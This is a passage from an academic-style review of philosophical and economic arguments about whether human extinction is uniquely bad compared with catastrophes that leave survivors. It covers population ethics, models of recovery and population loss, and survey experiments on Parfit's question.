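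Many people are drawn to a less strict position, the asymmetry, which says that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, calls this the common-sense view, though he has argued against it for decades. The asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be good, because some future people are bound to be miserable and the happiness of the others would not count against that misery.

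Mogensen shows that this does not follow. Compare three worlds:

| | Existing person | First newcomer | Second newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | does not exist | does not exist |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 3 is plausibly better than World 2, since the same people exist in both and one gains more than the other loses. World 2 is not worse than World 1, because adding lives worth living is neutral. So World 3 cannot be worse than World 1, even though it contains a miserable person. The happy life has offset the misery, which the philosopher John Broome calls "greedy" neutrality.

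Adding a neutral life can also cancel out a benefit to someone else. Suppose the first world contains one person with wellbeing at 5, and in the second that person is at 6 and a new person is at 1. The second world is not better than the first, even though the existing person gains and adding the new person is neutral. A third world, with both people at 5, is better than the second but only neutral compared with the first. If the second were better than the first, the third would have to be better than the first too. In the same way, the asymmetry can block the conclusion that survival is better than extinction, even when survival brings other benefits.

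### McMahan's explanation and Roberts's reply

McMahan regards extinction as the worst practically possible outcome, and tried to explain why in *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024). In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), Roberts reconstructs McMahan's explanation and argues that it lacks a step.

McMahan draws on a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile. If everyone takes it, nobody dies early and no existing person is worse off. McMahan still thinks the outcome is worse, so the reason must lie with the people who would otherwise have had good lives. He concludes that possible people matter for their own sake, not just as contributors to a total, and that they matter whether or not they ever exist. He also concludes that coming into existence with a good life benefits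 the person who lives it.

Roberts accepts all of this but thinks McMahan also has to show that missing out on existence counts against the world in which the person misses out. She proposes that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists in that world. A miserable child's loss therefore counts against the world where she suffers, but a happy child's loss does not count against a world where she is never conceived.

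McMahan objects that the two children deserve the same treatment. In the 1986 essay he reasoned that creating a miserable person is wrong because it harms that person. If so, creating a happy person must benefit that person, and since we have some reason to benefit people, we have some reason to create happy people. Roberts replies that the cases differ in whether the person who loses out exists, and that McMahan cannot simply assume this difference is irrelevant. She is right about that, but in her own rule she assumes that it is relevant. Neither has an argument that should persuade someone who starts with the other's view.

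McMahan's other case is harder for Roberts. We could populate a distant planet, where most people would have lives at +10 and a smaller number would have lives at −10. If only the misery counts, we have to leave the planet empty, which seems wrong. Roberts agrees that we may populate it, but she justifies this separately for each person, so that nobody's happiness has to make up for anyone else's misery. Each possible inhabitant has a large chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one, and a parent may take a similar gamble for a child.

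She also accepts that the populated planet is worse than the empty one if some people on it turn out to be miserable. Any long human future will contain some miserable people. Her reasoning therefore seems to rank such a future below extinction, other things equal, even though we are free to choose it. Believers in greedy neutrality can avoid that ranking, because on their view the happy lives may keep the misery from making the outcome worse.

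McMahan's view leads to its own dilemma, which Roberts quotes him as admitting. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If the reason to create a happy person is much stronger, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. Weak reasons might still add up to a strong reason to avoid extinction if enough happy people could exist in the future. Even if creating a happy person mattered only a millionth as much as saving a life, creating 10¹⁶ happy people would matter as much as saving 10 billion lives. But this assumes that very small reasons add up across people without limit, which many who reject the total view would deny.

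### Reasons that do not count future well-being

Someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy people may still want humanity to continue. Johann Frick argued in a 2017 paper, *On the Survival of Humanity*, that humanity is valuable in itself, like a natural wonder or a great work of art, and that recognising this value partly means caring whether humanity lasts. Mogensen notes that this explains why people want humanity to continue indefinitely without wanting as many people as possible to be alive at any one time.

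Frick's view distinguishes especially sharply between killing 99 and 100 per cent of people. Eighty million survivors are more than enough to keep humanity in existence, so the smaller war could leave the value of humanity's survival intact, while the larger war would destroy it. That value might remain even if the survivors never rebuilt. On the total view, a future of small farming villages could be nearly as bad as extinction, because it would contain far fewer people than the future we might have had. On Frick's view, it could be far better than extinction as long as the villagers lived well, since he wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state.

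G. A. Cohen defended a related attitude he called conservatism, a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when something better could replace them. For a conservative, a new intelligent species would do little to make up for losing ours. But Mogensen doubts that conservatism supports human survival as firmly as it seems to. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, and humanity's record is mixed. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be a special tragedy. People are also driving other species extinct fast enough to match past mass extinctions within as little as 300 years, and a conservative who values species has reason to object.

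Another reason is that our own lives depend on having successors. McMahan observed in 1986 that we rely on later generations to finish our projects, carry on our culture and appreciate what we have made, and that many activities would lose much of their meaning without them. Samuel Scheffler later developed this idea at length in *Death and the Afterlife* and *Why Worry About Future Generations?*.

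How much harm people suffer from knowing they are the last depends partly on how they die. If the bombs in Parfit's second war killed everyone within hours, nobody would have to live with that knowledge, whereas a generation that became infertile might live with it for decades. McMahan also saw that a loss to people now alive is already part of the harm that a war does to them, so he suggested that the development of our culture has value independently of what it does for us. Scheffler, too, held that humanity's own value gives us reason to ensure that generations continue in conditions where people can flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued instead that extinction would wrong earlier people who made sacrifices for the long-term future.

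Parfit's hope that humanity's greatest achievements lie ahead is another of these reasons, but it may not favour a long future. Mogensen suggests that it is better to value achievements by their average than by their sum. He thinks Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if it had ended after *Apocalypse Now*. Similarly, it might be better for a species past its peak to end than to continue in comfortable mediocrity.

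Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should be suspicious of all such additional values. He imagines a future in which every life is barely worth living, which he takes to be better than extinction. He then changes the lives one at a time until every life is barely not worth living, which he takes to be worse than extinction. At some point the future must stop being better than extinction. If only well-being matters, that happens when the bad lives exactly balance the good ones. If humanity's existence has value of its own, it should happen later, and Fanciullo asks how many more lives would have to change.

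Suppose there are a million lives, each worth +1 or −1, and that humanity's existence is worth H. If half the lives are good and half bad, total well-being is zero. Turning another k good lives into bad ones lowers it to −2k, so the future stops being better than extinction when k reaches H/2. If H is less than 2, turning just one good life bad makes the future worse than extinction, and humanity's value hardly seems to matter. If H is 1,000, the threshold is 500 lives. Fanciullo objects that nobody could justify choosing 500 over 400 or 5,000.

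A defender could say that over some range the future is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. People sometimes compare Einstein's genius with Bach's in this way. Fanciullo replies that the problem remains, because the range must end somewhere and any endpoint looks just as arbitrary.

Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown additional value views to be false. His argument shows that we do not know H, but we are often uncertain in this way. Nobody can say exactly how much money a city should spend to save a great cathedral, yet few people infer that the cathedral is valuable only for the pleasure it gives. The conflict also arises only when future lives are bad on balance. If they are good, their well-being and humanity's own value both count against extinction, so we don't have to weigh one against the other. Additional values matter most to people who reject Fanciullo's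 alternative. Anyone who thinks that the happiness of unborn people gives us no reason to create them needs something like Frick's or Scheffler's argument to explain why the last 1 per cent is special.

### Views on which extinction adds little or could be a gain

Émile Torres thinks the loss of the last 1 per cent of humanity has no special significance. Torres's 2023 book *Human Extinction* distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and defends an "equivalence view" on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be terrible because of what it did to its victims, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, there would be nothing to regret.

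Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Under contractualism, only the last two, the harms to existing people, count. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* similarly explores a moral view on which some kinds of extinction, caused by people no longer having children, would be permissible.

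The equivalence view makes likelihood far more important in setting priorities. If a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people is ten times as likely as extinction, it accounts for about ten times as many expected deaths, and the view offers no reason to give extinction extra weight. Glover's pill is a good test of the view, because anyone who agrees with McMahan that taking it would be terrible, even if everyone was willing, has to reject equivalence.

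Other dissenters think that extinction might make the world better. According to negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this implies it would be good to use a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that Smart's objection leaves out other animals, whose suffering might continue or increase without us. So the theory supports ending all creatures that suffer, but not necessarily human extinction alone.

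Few philosophers now defend negative utilitarianism, but milder theories also give suffering priority. Suppose 19 of every 20 future lives would be good, and the other would be as bad as each of those was good. That future is well worth having if misery and happiness count equally, but extinction is better if misery counts more than 19 times as much. Theories that give suffering priority still imply that extinction is an enormous loss, unless they give suffering so much weight that extinction becomes an enormous gain.

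Whether the future would be good on balance is therefore crucial, and Mogensen thinks we should not assume that it would be. In one international survey, about 84 per cent of people said they were very or quite happy. But American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, many in conditions that some observers consider worse than not living at all. The number of wild vertebrates has also fallen steeply, which is a further harm of human civilisation if their lives are good but may be a benefit if their lives are bad. Near the end of his life, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would already close most of the farms, so going from there to extinction matters because of how the survivors' descendants would treat each other and other animals over the following centuries.

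Even someone who expects a good future may dislike the gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares doing nothing with giving to a fund that works for a long happy future, and with giving to a foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. He uses these illustrative figures:

| Future | Value | Probability if we do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
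| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

The happy-future fund makes the best future more likely, but it also slightly raises the chance of the worst, since an attempt to secure a long, happy future may produce a long but unhappy one. Supporting the fund still has the highest expected value. Pettigrew then uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for caution. It applies a function R to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If R(x) = x¹·⁵, a birdwatcher would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as a guaranteed 35. That is fairly mild caution, but it cuts the weight of a one-in-a-million chance of the best future to one in a billion, and raises the weight of the worst future by half. Pettigrew calculates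 that anyone more cautious than this should support the foundation that works to bring about extinction.

He suspects that bolder people should too. He thinks that when a choice could seriously harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. For example, a climber leading a roped party should turn back from a dangerous slope if three members would want to, even if the other five would go on.

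Pettigrew considers several ways to resist this conclusion. We could reject Buchak's theory and return to expected value. We could hold that art and knowledge make a good future better while nothing makes a miserable one correspondingly worse, or that humanity's existence is valuable whatever people do. He finds some hope in such changes but thinks they are rather ad hoc, and he doubts that humanity's potential adds value to a future in which people never fulfil it. Future people might also be less averse to risk than we are, but he gives extra weight to those who would suffer if things went badly.

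A more direct objection is to his figures, which assume that a gift to the foundation lowers the chances of the happy and the miserable future by the same amount, 2 in 10 billion. That is a fifth of the chance of the miserable future but only one part in 5,000 of the chance of the happy one. If the gift instead lowered the chance of every future in which humanity survives by the same proportion, losing the mediocre ones would outweigh everything else, and the cautious donor would want humanity to survive.

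Pettigrew's conclusion does follow from some other figures. Suppose the happy future has a 1 per cent chance and the miserable one 0.2 per cent, and a gift would lower the chance of every future in which humanity survives by the same proportion. With R(x) = x¹·⁵, the donor would prefer extinction, although expected value would strongly favour survival. Risk aversion can therefore reverse the usual preference for survival, but only if terrible futures are likely enough. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak used her theory to argue that we should spend money on averting extinction before improving the health of people alive now.

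The table below assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war would recover. Extinction differs from that war in degree if it only causes more of the same losses, and in kind if it destroys something that the survivors would have preserved.

| Theory | What killing the last 80 million adds to their deaths | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The loss of all later well-being | Degree, but possibly millions of times greater |
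| Critical-level view | The loss of later well-being above the critical level, or a gain if lives would fall below it | Degree |
| Average view | A change in the average, which has a ceiling unless the background population is large | Degree |
| Person-affecting view | Nothing | Degree, about 1 per cent more deaths |
| Asymmetry with greedy neutrality | No clear loss or gain | Degree at most |
| Roberts's view | No loss from happy people not existing, and less misery later | Degree |
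| Priority for suffering | The loss of later happiness, set against a more heavily weighted reduction in misery | Degree, and possibly a gain |
| Frick's value of humanity | The loss of humanity itself | Kind |
| Scheffler's dependence on successors | The loss of anyone to carry on what people value | Kind |
| Torres's equivalence view | Nothing | Degree, about 1 per cent more deaths |
| Total view with Pettigrew's risk aversion | The loss of good futures, set against escape from terrible ones | Degree, and possibly a gain |

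## Models of a future damaged but not ended

Supporters of a dual focus believe that the long-run future matters more than anything else, but they doubt that preventing extinction should come first. A catastrophe with survivors could matter as much as extinction if it did enough lasting damage, and how much is enough depends on how likely each event is.

### The break-even condition

Let E be the probability of extinction over some period, C the probability of a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and D that catastrophe's proportional loss. Extinction has a proportional loss of 1, so its expected cost is E. The expected cost of the other catastrophe is C × D. The two dangers are equal when

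C × D = E, or D = E/C.

If the chance of a catastrophe with survivors is again 5 per cent and the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the break-even value of D is 0.001/0.05, or 2 per cent. Forecasts of both probabilities vary widely, but the condition can be applied to any of them.

A 1-in-50 chance of never recovering would reduce the future's expected value by 2 per cent, and so would a certain recovery to a future worth 2 per cent less. Suppose survivors recover with probability q, a recovered future is worth g times what the future would otherwise have been worth, and an unrecovered one is worth nothing. The expected share of the future's value lost, D, is then 1 − qg. If q and g are both 99 per cent, D is 1.99 per cent. To be sure that D is well below 2 per cent, one has to be very confident that survivors would rebuild and that what they built would be just as good.

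D is the loss given that the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that assessments of recovery after a collapse must state this condition explicitly. A forecaster who puts the chance of a permanent collapse this century at 0.1 per cent has already included the chance of the disaster itself, so multiplying that figure by 5 per cent would count the chance of the disaster twice. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A dark age of several centuries might take away very little of a future that lasts for millions of years.

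A single value of D also hides large differences in severity. Suppose the 5 per cent consists of a 4.5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills one person in twenty and removes 0.1 per cent of the future's value, and a 0.5 per cent chance of one that kills most people and removes 10 per cent. The expected loss is 0.045 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.1, or about 0.055 per cent of the future's value. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the rarer disaster, and the total is roughly half the expected loss from extinction.

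Funders can reduce C × D by lowering either factor. Food reserves that halved D would protect the long-run future as much as diplomacy that halved C.

### Beckstead's case for a dual focus

Beckstead never estimated D. He thought level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, were so much more likely than extinction (his level 2) that even a modest chance of lasting damage would put their total danger "in the same rough ballpark" as extinction's.

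His general reason for expecting such damage was that the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and historians don't agree on what caused it. David Christian, who studies history on the largest scales, told him that something like industrialisation was more or less inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought instead that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual European culture of experiment and of questioning authority, without which nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers. Survivors would probably industrialise again if Christian is right, but if Mokyr is right, they might keep their farms and towns and still lose whatever produced modern science.

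Beckstead also described specific ways the survivors' future could be worse. Science needs experienced researchers whose skills textbooks don't fully capture, students to learn from them, inventors to apply the results, and institutions to support them all. Fairly few places have all of these. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest might stall science for decades, or end it as a continuing tradition. During a long stall, people could use up fossil fuels before finding replacements, or kill themselves off with weapons they still knew how to make. If science never revived, they might never develop the technology to settle space.

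Even if science recovered, the world might lose its tolerance or democratic institutions, and wars between states might become more common again. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a similar programme with better technology could be far more dangerous. Beckstead also worried about who would be in charge when later technologies arrived. He thought less careful scientists working for an authoritarian government in a violent world would be much more likely to build a superintelligent AI with the wrong values.

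Several of these scenarios eventually end in extinction. In the break-even condition, the first catastrophe's D includes that later extinction, because it would not have happened without the first catastrophe.

A catastrophe might also improve the survivors' prospects. It might lead people to prepare for something worse. If modern civilisation does more harm than good, interrupting it could be a gain. A catastrophe might also set industry back further than science and social progress, so that people would be wiser by the time they developed the most dangerous technologies.

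Beckstead thought these benefits were smaller than the harms. People often cite the 1918 influenza as a reason to prepare for pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. There are less harmful ways to correct the faults of modern life than letting hundreds of millions of people die. He also thought it very hard to prepare for a technology decades in advance, whereas capable people and sound institutions would help whenever it arrived.

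He acknowledged that he had not fully explained this judgement. This matters because if the harms remove 4 per cent of the future's value and the benefits restore 3 per cent, D falls to 1 per cent, half of what the break-even condition requires in the example. Our ignorance of the long-term effects makes it hard to be confident that a catastrophe would do no lasting harm, but equally hard to judge the size of the benefits.

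Beckstead made an exception for advanced AI because E/C could be much higher for it than for other risks. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that people in stocked bunkers would survive most disasters, but that a machine superintelligence could seek out anyone who threatened its goals. If an AI catastrophe is half as likely to kill everyone as to leave survivors, the two dangers are equal when D is 50 per cent. Beckstead still thought deliberate misuse of AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by an AI with the wrong values, though he called this the most debatable of his examples.

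### Rebuilding from a harder start

The worry about depleted resources leads to a simple model in which successive civilisations pick fruit from the same tree. Each takes the fruit that is easiest to reach, so the next has to climb higher. In this model, the harm of a catastrophe is the fall in the chance that humanity ever flourishes, meaning that it spreads to other stars and lasts as long as the universe allows. Rebuilding industry is only a step towards that, and a rebuilt civilisation would still have to get through its own time of perils.

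If that dangerous stage lasts N years and the chance of collapse each year is r, a civilisation survives it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Suppose each rebuilt civilisation takes f times as long to pass through the stage as the one before, because its fuel and ores are harder to reach. The second then takes fN years, the third f²N, and so on.

Suppose the stage began with the first nuclear weapons and takes 120 years at today's pace, so about 40 years remain. With r at 0.1 per cent, our chance of getting through is 96 per cent. If f is 4, the next civilisation needs 480 years and has a 62 per cent chance, and the one after that needs 1,920 years and has a 15 per cent chance. If survivors always rebuild, humanity's total chance of eventually flourishing, across all possible attempts, is 99 per cent without a collapse now and 67 per cent with one. The proportional loss from the collapse is therefore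 about 32 per cent.

The table gives the proportional loss for other values of r and f. The last column shows how large the loss must be for collapse to match a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction over the same 40 years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | f = 2 | f = 4 | f = 16 | Loss needed to match extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 32% | 85% | 2.5% |
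| 0.3% | 34% | 74% | over 99% | 0.9% |

The conclusion depends on the numbers used, as the table shows. In every column, extinction is the larger danger at a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, and collapse is the larger danger at 0.1 per cent. The answer changes quickly because a higher r makes a collapse more likely now and also makes it harder for any later civilisation to succeed. Nobody has a good estimate of f. Survivors could lower it by reusing the steel and copper in abandoned cities, but much of that metal would corrode or scatter within a few centuries. If f were 1, a collapse would cause no loss in this model, because humanity would have unlimited attempts, each as promising as the last.

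In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate repeated collapses in more detail. They give each of ten imagined futures for the next 1,000 years a stock of resources, a rate of use and a yearly chance of disaster. When the stock runs out or a disaster strikes, the civilisation loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

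In the Living with the Land scenario, the first stock of resources lasts 240 years. A collapse then destroys 80 per cent of technology, a century of dormancy follows, and the new stock lasts only 24 years before the next collapse. This civilisation is active for 384 years out of 1,000, the lowest share in any of the scenarios. The equations also imply that its technology, which starts at 1 and reaches 2.4 before the first collapse, later peaks at only about 0.2. The civilisation still counts as active whenever any resources remain, so survivors could count as recovering repeatedly without regaining their initial level of technology.

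Blanco and colleagues find that the rate of resource use and the share of resources restored after a collapse usually affect the results most. They chose the values to fit their scenarios rather than estimating them from historical cases. Every collapse in the model leads to another start, so we cannot use the model to estimate how likely survivors are to fail altogether.

### Whether a smaller population stays smaller

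Survivors could regain all their technology and still leave far fewer descendants. On the total view, a future with half as many equally happy people in every century is worth half as much. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view's claim that the number of future people matters, and ask whether population would return to its old path after a catastrophe.

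Alexandrie and Eden begin with a donor deciding which risks to reduce. Governments in their model care only about people now alive, and divide their safety budgets so that the last dollar saves as many present lives whichever risk they spend it on. Suppose that this dollar lowers the probability of some event by c, and that the event would kill a share k of the people now alive and cause the loss of a share D of all present and future lives. Governments make c × k equal to the same number, λ, for every risk, so c = λ/k. A donor who cares about all generations gains c × D from a dollar, which is λ × D/k. Since λ is the same for every risk, the donor needs to know only D/k to compare them. They call D/k the long-term value ratio.

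For extinction, the ratio of the share of the future lost to the share of people killed is 1. For a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people and removes 2 per cent of the future, the ratio is 0.2, so a donor's money does a fifth as much good preventing it as preventing extinction. In this model, a dollar lowers the probability of the smaller catastrophe by ten times as much as it lowers the probability of extinction, but each extinction averted saves 50 times as much of the future. Money can do more good against extinction even when the expected loss from the two dangers is equal, as it is if the smaller catastrophe has a probability of 5 per cent and extinction has a probability of 0.1 per cent.

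Whether D is as small as 2 per cent depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models, starting with a catastrophe that kills people but leaves land, machines and buildings intact.

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, so they are richer and have larger families until the population is back at its limit. The loss fades, and the ratio is below 1.
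- In the social determinants model, people have as many children as their culture considers normal, whatever they earn. If half of humanity dies, the population stays half as large as it would have been. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.
- In the Barro-Becker model, named after two economists, parents weigh their own consumption against having children. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but wages have also risen, so time spent raising a child costs more in lost earnings. The population may partly recover or shrink further, depending on which effect is stronger.

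With standard values for the Barro-Becker model, the population partly recovers after a catastrophe that kills less than 13 per cent of people, but declines further after a larger one. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an EA Forum summary of the version published in 2025, gives the highest ratio as just under 2.4, for a catastrophe that kills about 35 per cent of people and eventually leaves the population more than 80 per cent smaller. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into these figures, which they take to show only that a ratio above 1 is possible.

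Parfit's 99 per cent war cannot score much above extinction in this way, because its ratio is at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, as long as D is no more than 1.

The predictions change if the catastrophe also destroys property. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, houses and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person don't change, and people choose to have the same number of children. In both the Barro-Becker and social determinants models, the population then stays half as large as it would have been. Alexandrie notes in his summary that the Malthusian model gives the same result if the war also ruins natural resources in the same proportion. A war or an asteroid impact might therefore do more lasting harm to population than a pandemic that killed as many people, although the pandemic might do more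 if the Barro-Becker decline set in.

The same reasoning suggests that saving lives today could add a very large number of future people. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If each person added this way increases every later generation in the same proportion, and the future holds 10²⁴ people, then $100 adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives. That is more than 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $100 spent on preventing biological catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden don't take the figure literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold forever. But the long-run case for preventing extinction also relies on multiplying a small effect by an enormous future, so anyone who accepts that method for extinction needs a reason to reject it for saving lives today.

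One possible reason is that the largest futures are the ones in which population losses fade. Alexandrie and Eden say that economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern birth rates, which have fallen as people have grown richer. They add that it could become relevant again if families with many children came to make up most of the population, or if AI-driven growth ran into limits on energy or land. They concede in a footnote that such futures, even if unlikely, might contain most of the value at stake.

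Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a Malthusian future with 1,000 times as many people as the alternative. A war that halves the population would not change the value of that future but would halve the value of the other. The war would therefore reduce expected value by (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000), or about 0.45 per cent, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that the loss of population would be permanent.

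Delay would add little to that. If humanity eventually spreads between galaxies, each year of waiting puts about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per cent of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, according to an estimate by Ord that Alexandrie and Eden cite. A setback of 1,000 years would put only 0.00002 per cent out of reach.

*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* adds an objection to the donor's problem. Nobody can buy protection only against pandemics that kill exactly 35 per cent of people. Vaccine research, for example, lowers the chance of mild pandemics, terrible ones and ones that could kill everyone. The ratio for any real project is therefore an average over many severities, which makes it harder to show either that preventing extinction is the best use of money or that something else is better.

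*Population after a catastrophe*, a 2023 report from the research group CEARCH, favours a model close to the social determinants one. If women had four surviving children each, a world of 1 billion could return to 8 billion in three generations. But people accustomed to one or two children would probably not want so many, and their preferences would outlast the disaster. Population would then peak well below today's level and start to shrink, leaving fewer people and less time to find a remedy. The report also suggests that societies that recovered their numbers might do so under authoritarian governments or by restricting women's lives, so full recovery could come with worse values. A commenter questioned the link between powerful governments and authoritarian ones, noting that dictatorships seem to be most common in poor countries whose governments can do little.

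### Futures that are only somewhat worse

Most of the losses of value discussed so far involve a disaster. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, extends the argument to political choices. It criticises Maxipok, Bostrom's name for the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

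Its main example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future permanently 5 per cent worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the world government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

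Maxipok would be a safer rule if the future were almost certain to be either superb or nearly worthless. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might improve until they were close to the best possible. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Groups with different values might also divide up the stars, and the future's value would then depend on how much each group controlled. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the paper, defended a weaker form of Bostrom's idea. In the commenter's view, most permanent arrangements that led us away from the best futures would destroy over 90 per cent of the value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

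This dispute matters less to whether extinction deserves special attention than it may seem. Even if every future is either superb or worthless, a war that gives survivors a 1-in-50 chance of a worthless one has a D of 2 per cent. Working on extinction alone is justified only if the effects of every lesser catastrophe eventually disappear, even those on values and institutions. Forethought rejects that claim. It expects that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and thinks a permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

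Forethought's *Better Futures* roughly calculates how much could be at stake after survival. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity does not survive, and that a surviving humanity achieves 10 per cent of what it could. Eliminating the risk gains 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making the survivors' future as good as possible without reducing the risk gains 80 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, or 72 per cent. But nobody knows how to make the future that good, and a funder would have to ask how much a given sum could change each figure.

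### When the loss is negative or greater than 1

Proportional loss, D, is the fall in the future's expected value after a catastrophe, V − V(C), divided by the fall after extinction, V − V(X). D can lie outside the range 0 to 1, and it is negative if the catastrophe improves the future. Suppose that a later pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that an earlier, smaller one would frighten governments into halving that risk but leave a 2 per cent chance that civilisation never recovered. If a safe future is worth 1, and extinction and a failure to recover are both worth 0, the future is worth 0.9 without the smaller pandemic and 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931, with it. D is therefore about −3 per cent. The same precautions taken without the smaller pandemic would raise the value to 0.95, so the negative D is no reason to welcome it, even for someone who ignores its victims.

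D, the proportional loss, is greater than 1 if the survivors' future is worse than no future at all. Suppose V, the value of an undamaged future, is 100, extinction is worth 0, and a permanent regime of cruelty is worth −20. D is then 1.2 for the regime, and a funder should pay more to prevent the regime than to prevent extinction if the two are equally likely and equally easy to prevent.

The ratio is misleading for anyone who thinks that extinction would be an improvement. If V is −10, V(X) is 0 and V(C) is −20, the catastrophe makes a bad future worse, but D is −1, as if the catastrophe were a benefit. One then has to compare the values directly.

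Forethought points out that some ordinary intuitions imply that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. Many people feel that a happy, free society of 100 billion is already close to as good as the world could get, yet that a larger hell is always worse than a smaller one. If goodness has a limit and badness has none, filling the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of that greater than 1 in 10²² would then outweigh the chance of the best future. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought such futures very unlikely because people who would rather die could usually end their lives, except when someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat. Because the threshold is so low, even slight doubt about this reply preserves the conclusion, unless one rejects the limit on goodness or refuses to let such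 tiny probabilities decide.

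## Experiments on how people judge extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him and see the first 99 per cent of deaths as the greater loss, but nobody tested this for 35 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his question to more than 2,300 people. Most disagreed with Parfit, though agreement rose sharply when the question included a few extra sentences.

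### Parfit's question with 80 per cent dead

Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans how they felt about human extinction, since people might disagree with Parfit simply because extinction doesn't trouble them. Seventy-eight per cent said it would be bad. Participants also rated how strongly they felt about the need to prevent it, averaging 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the main experiment, 1,251 British adults on an online survey platform compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues avoided the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and they lowered Parfit's 99 per cent to make recovery more believable. With 8 billion people alive, 80 per cent leaves 1.6 billion survivors instead of 80 million. Going from 80 to 100 per cent therefore adds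 one death for every four in the smaller catastrophe, a bigger difference than in Parfit's version even for someone who considers only the number of deaths. Even fewer people might have agreed with Parfit if the experiment had used his figures.

Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dead. Those who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant saw one of five randomly chosen versions of the question. The control version was the plain question, and the others changed it as follows.

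- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras, and no people.
- **Sterilisation:** nobody dies, but 80 or 100 per cent of people can no longer have children.
- **Reminder:** the plain question, plus a request to consider long-term consequences. The text points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but not from extinction.
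- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression. After the smaller catastrophe, it first returns to its original size.

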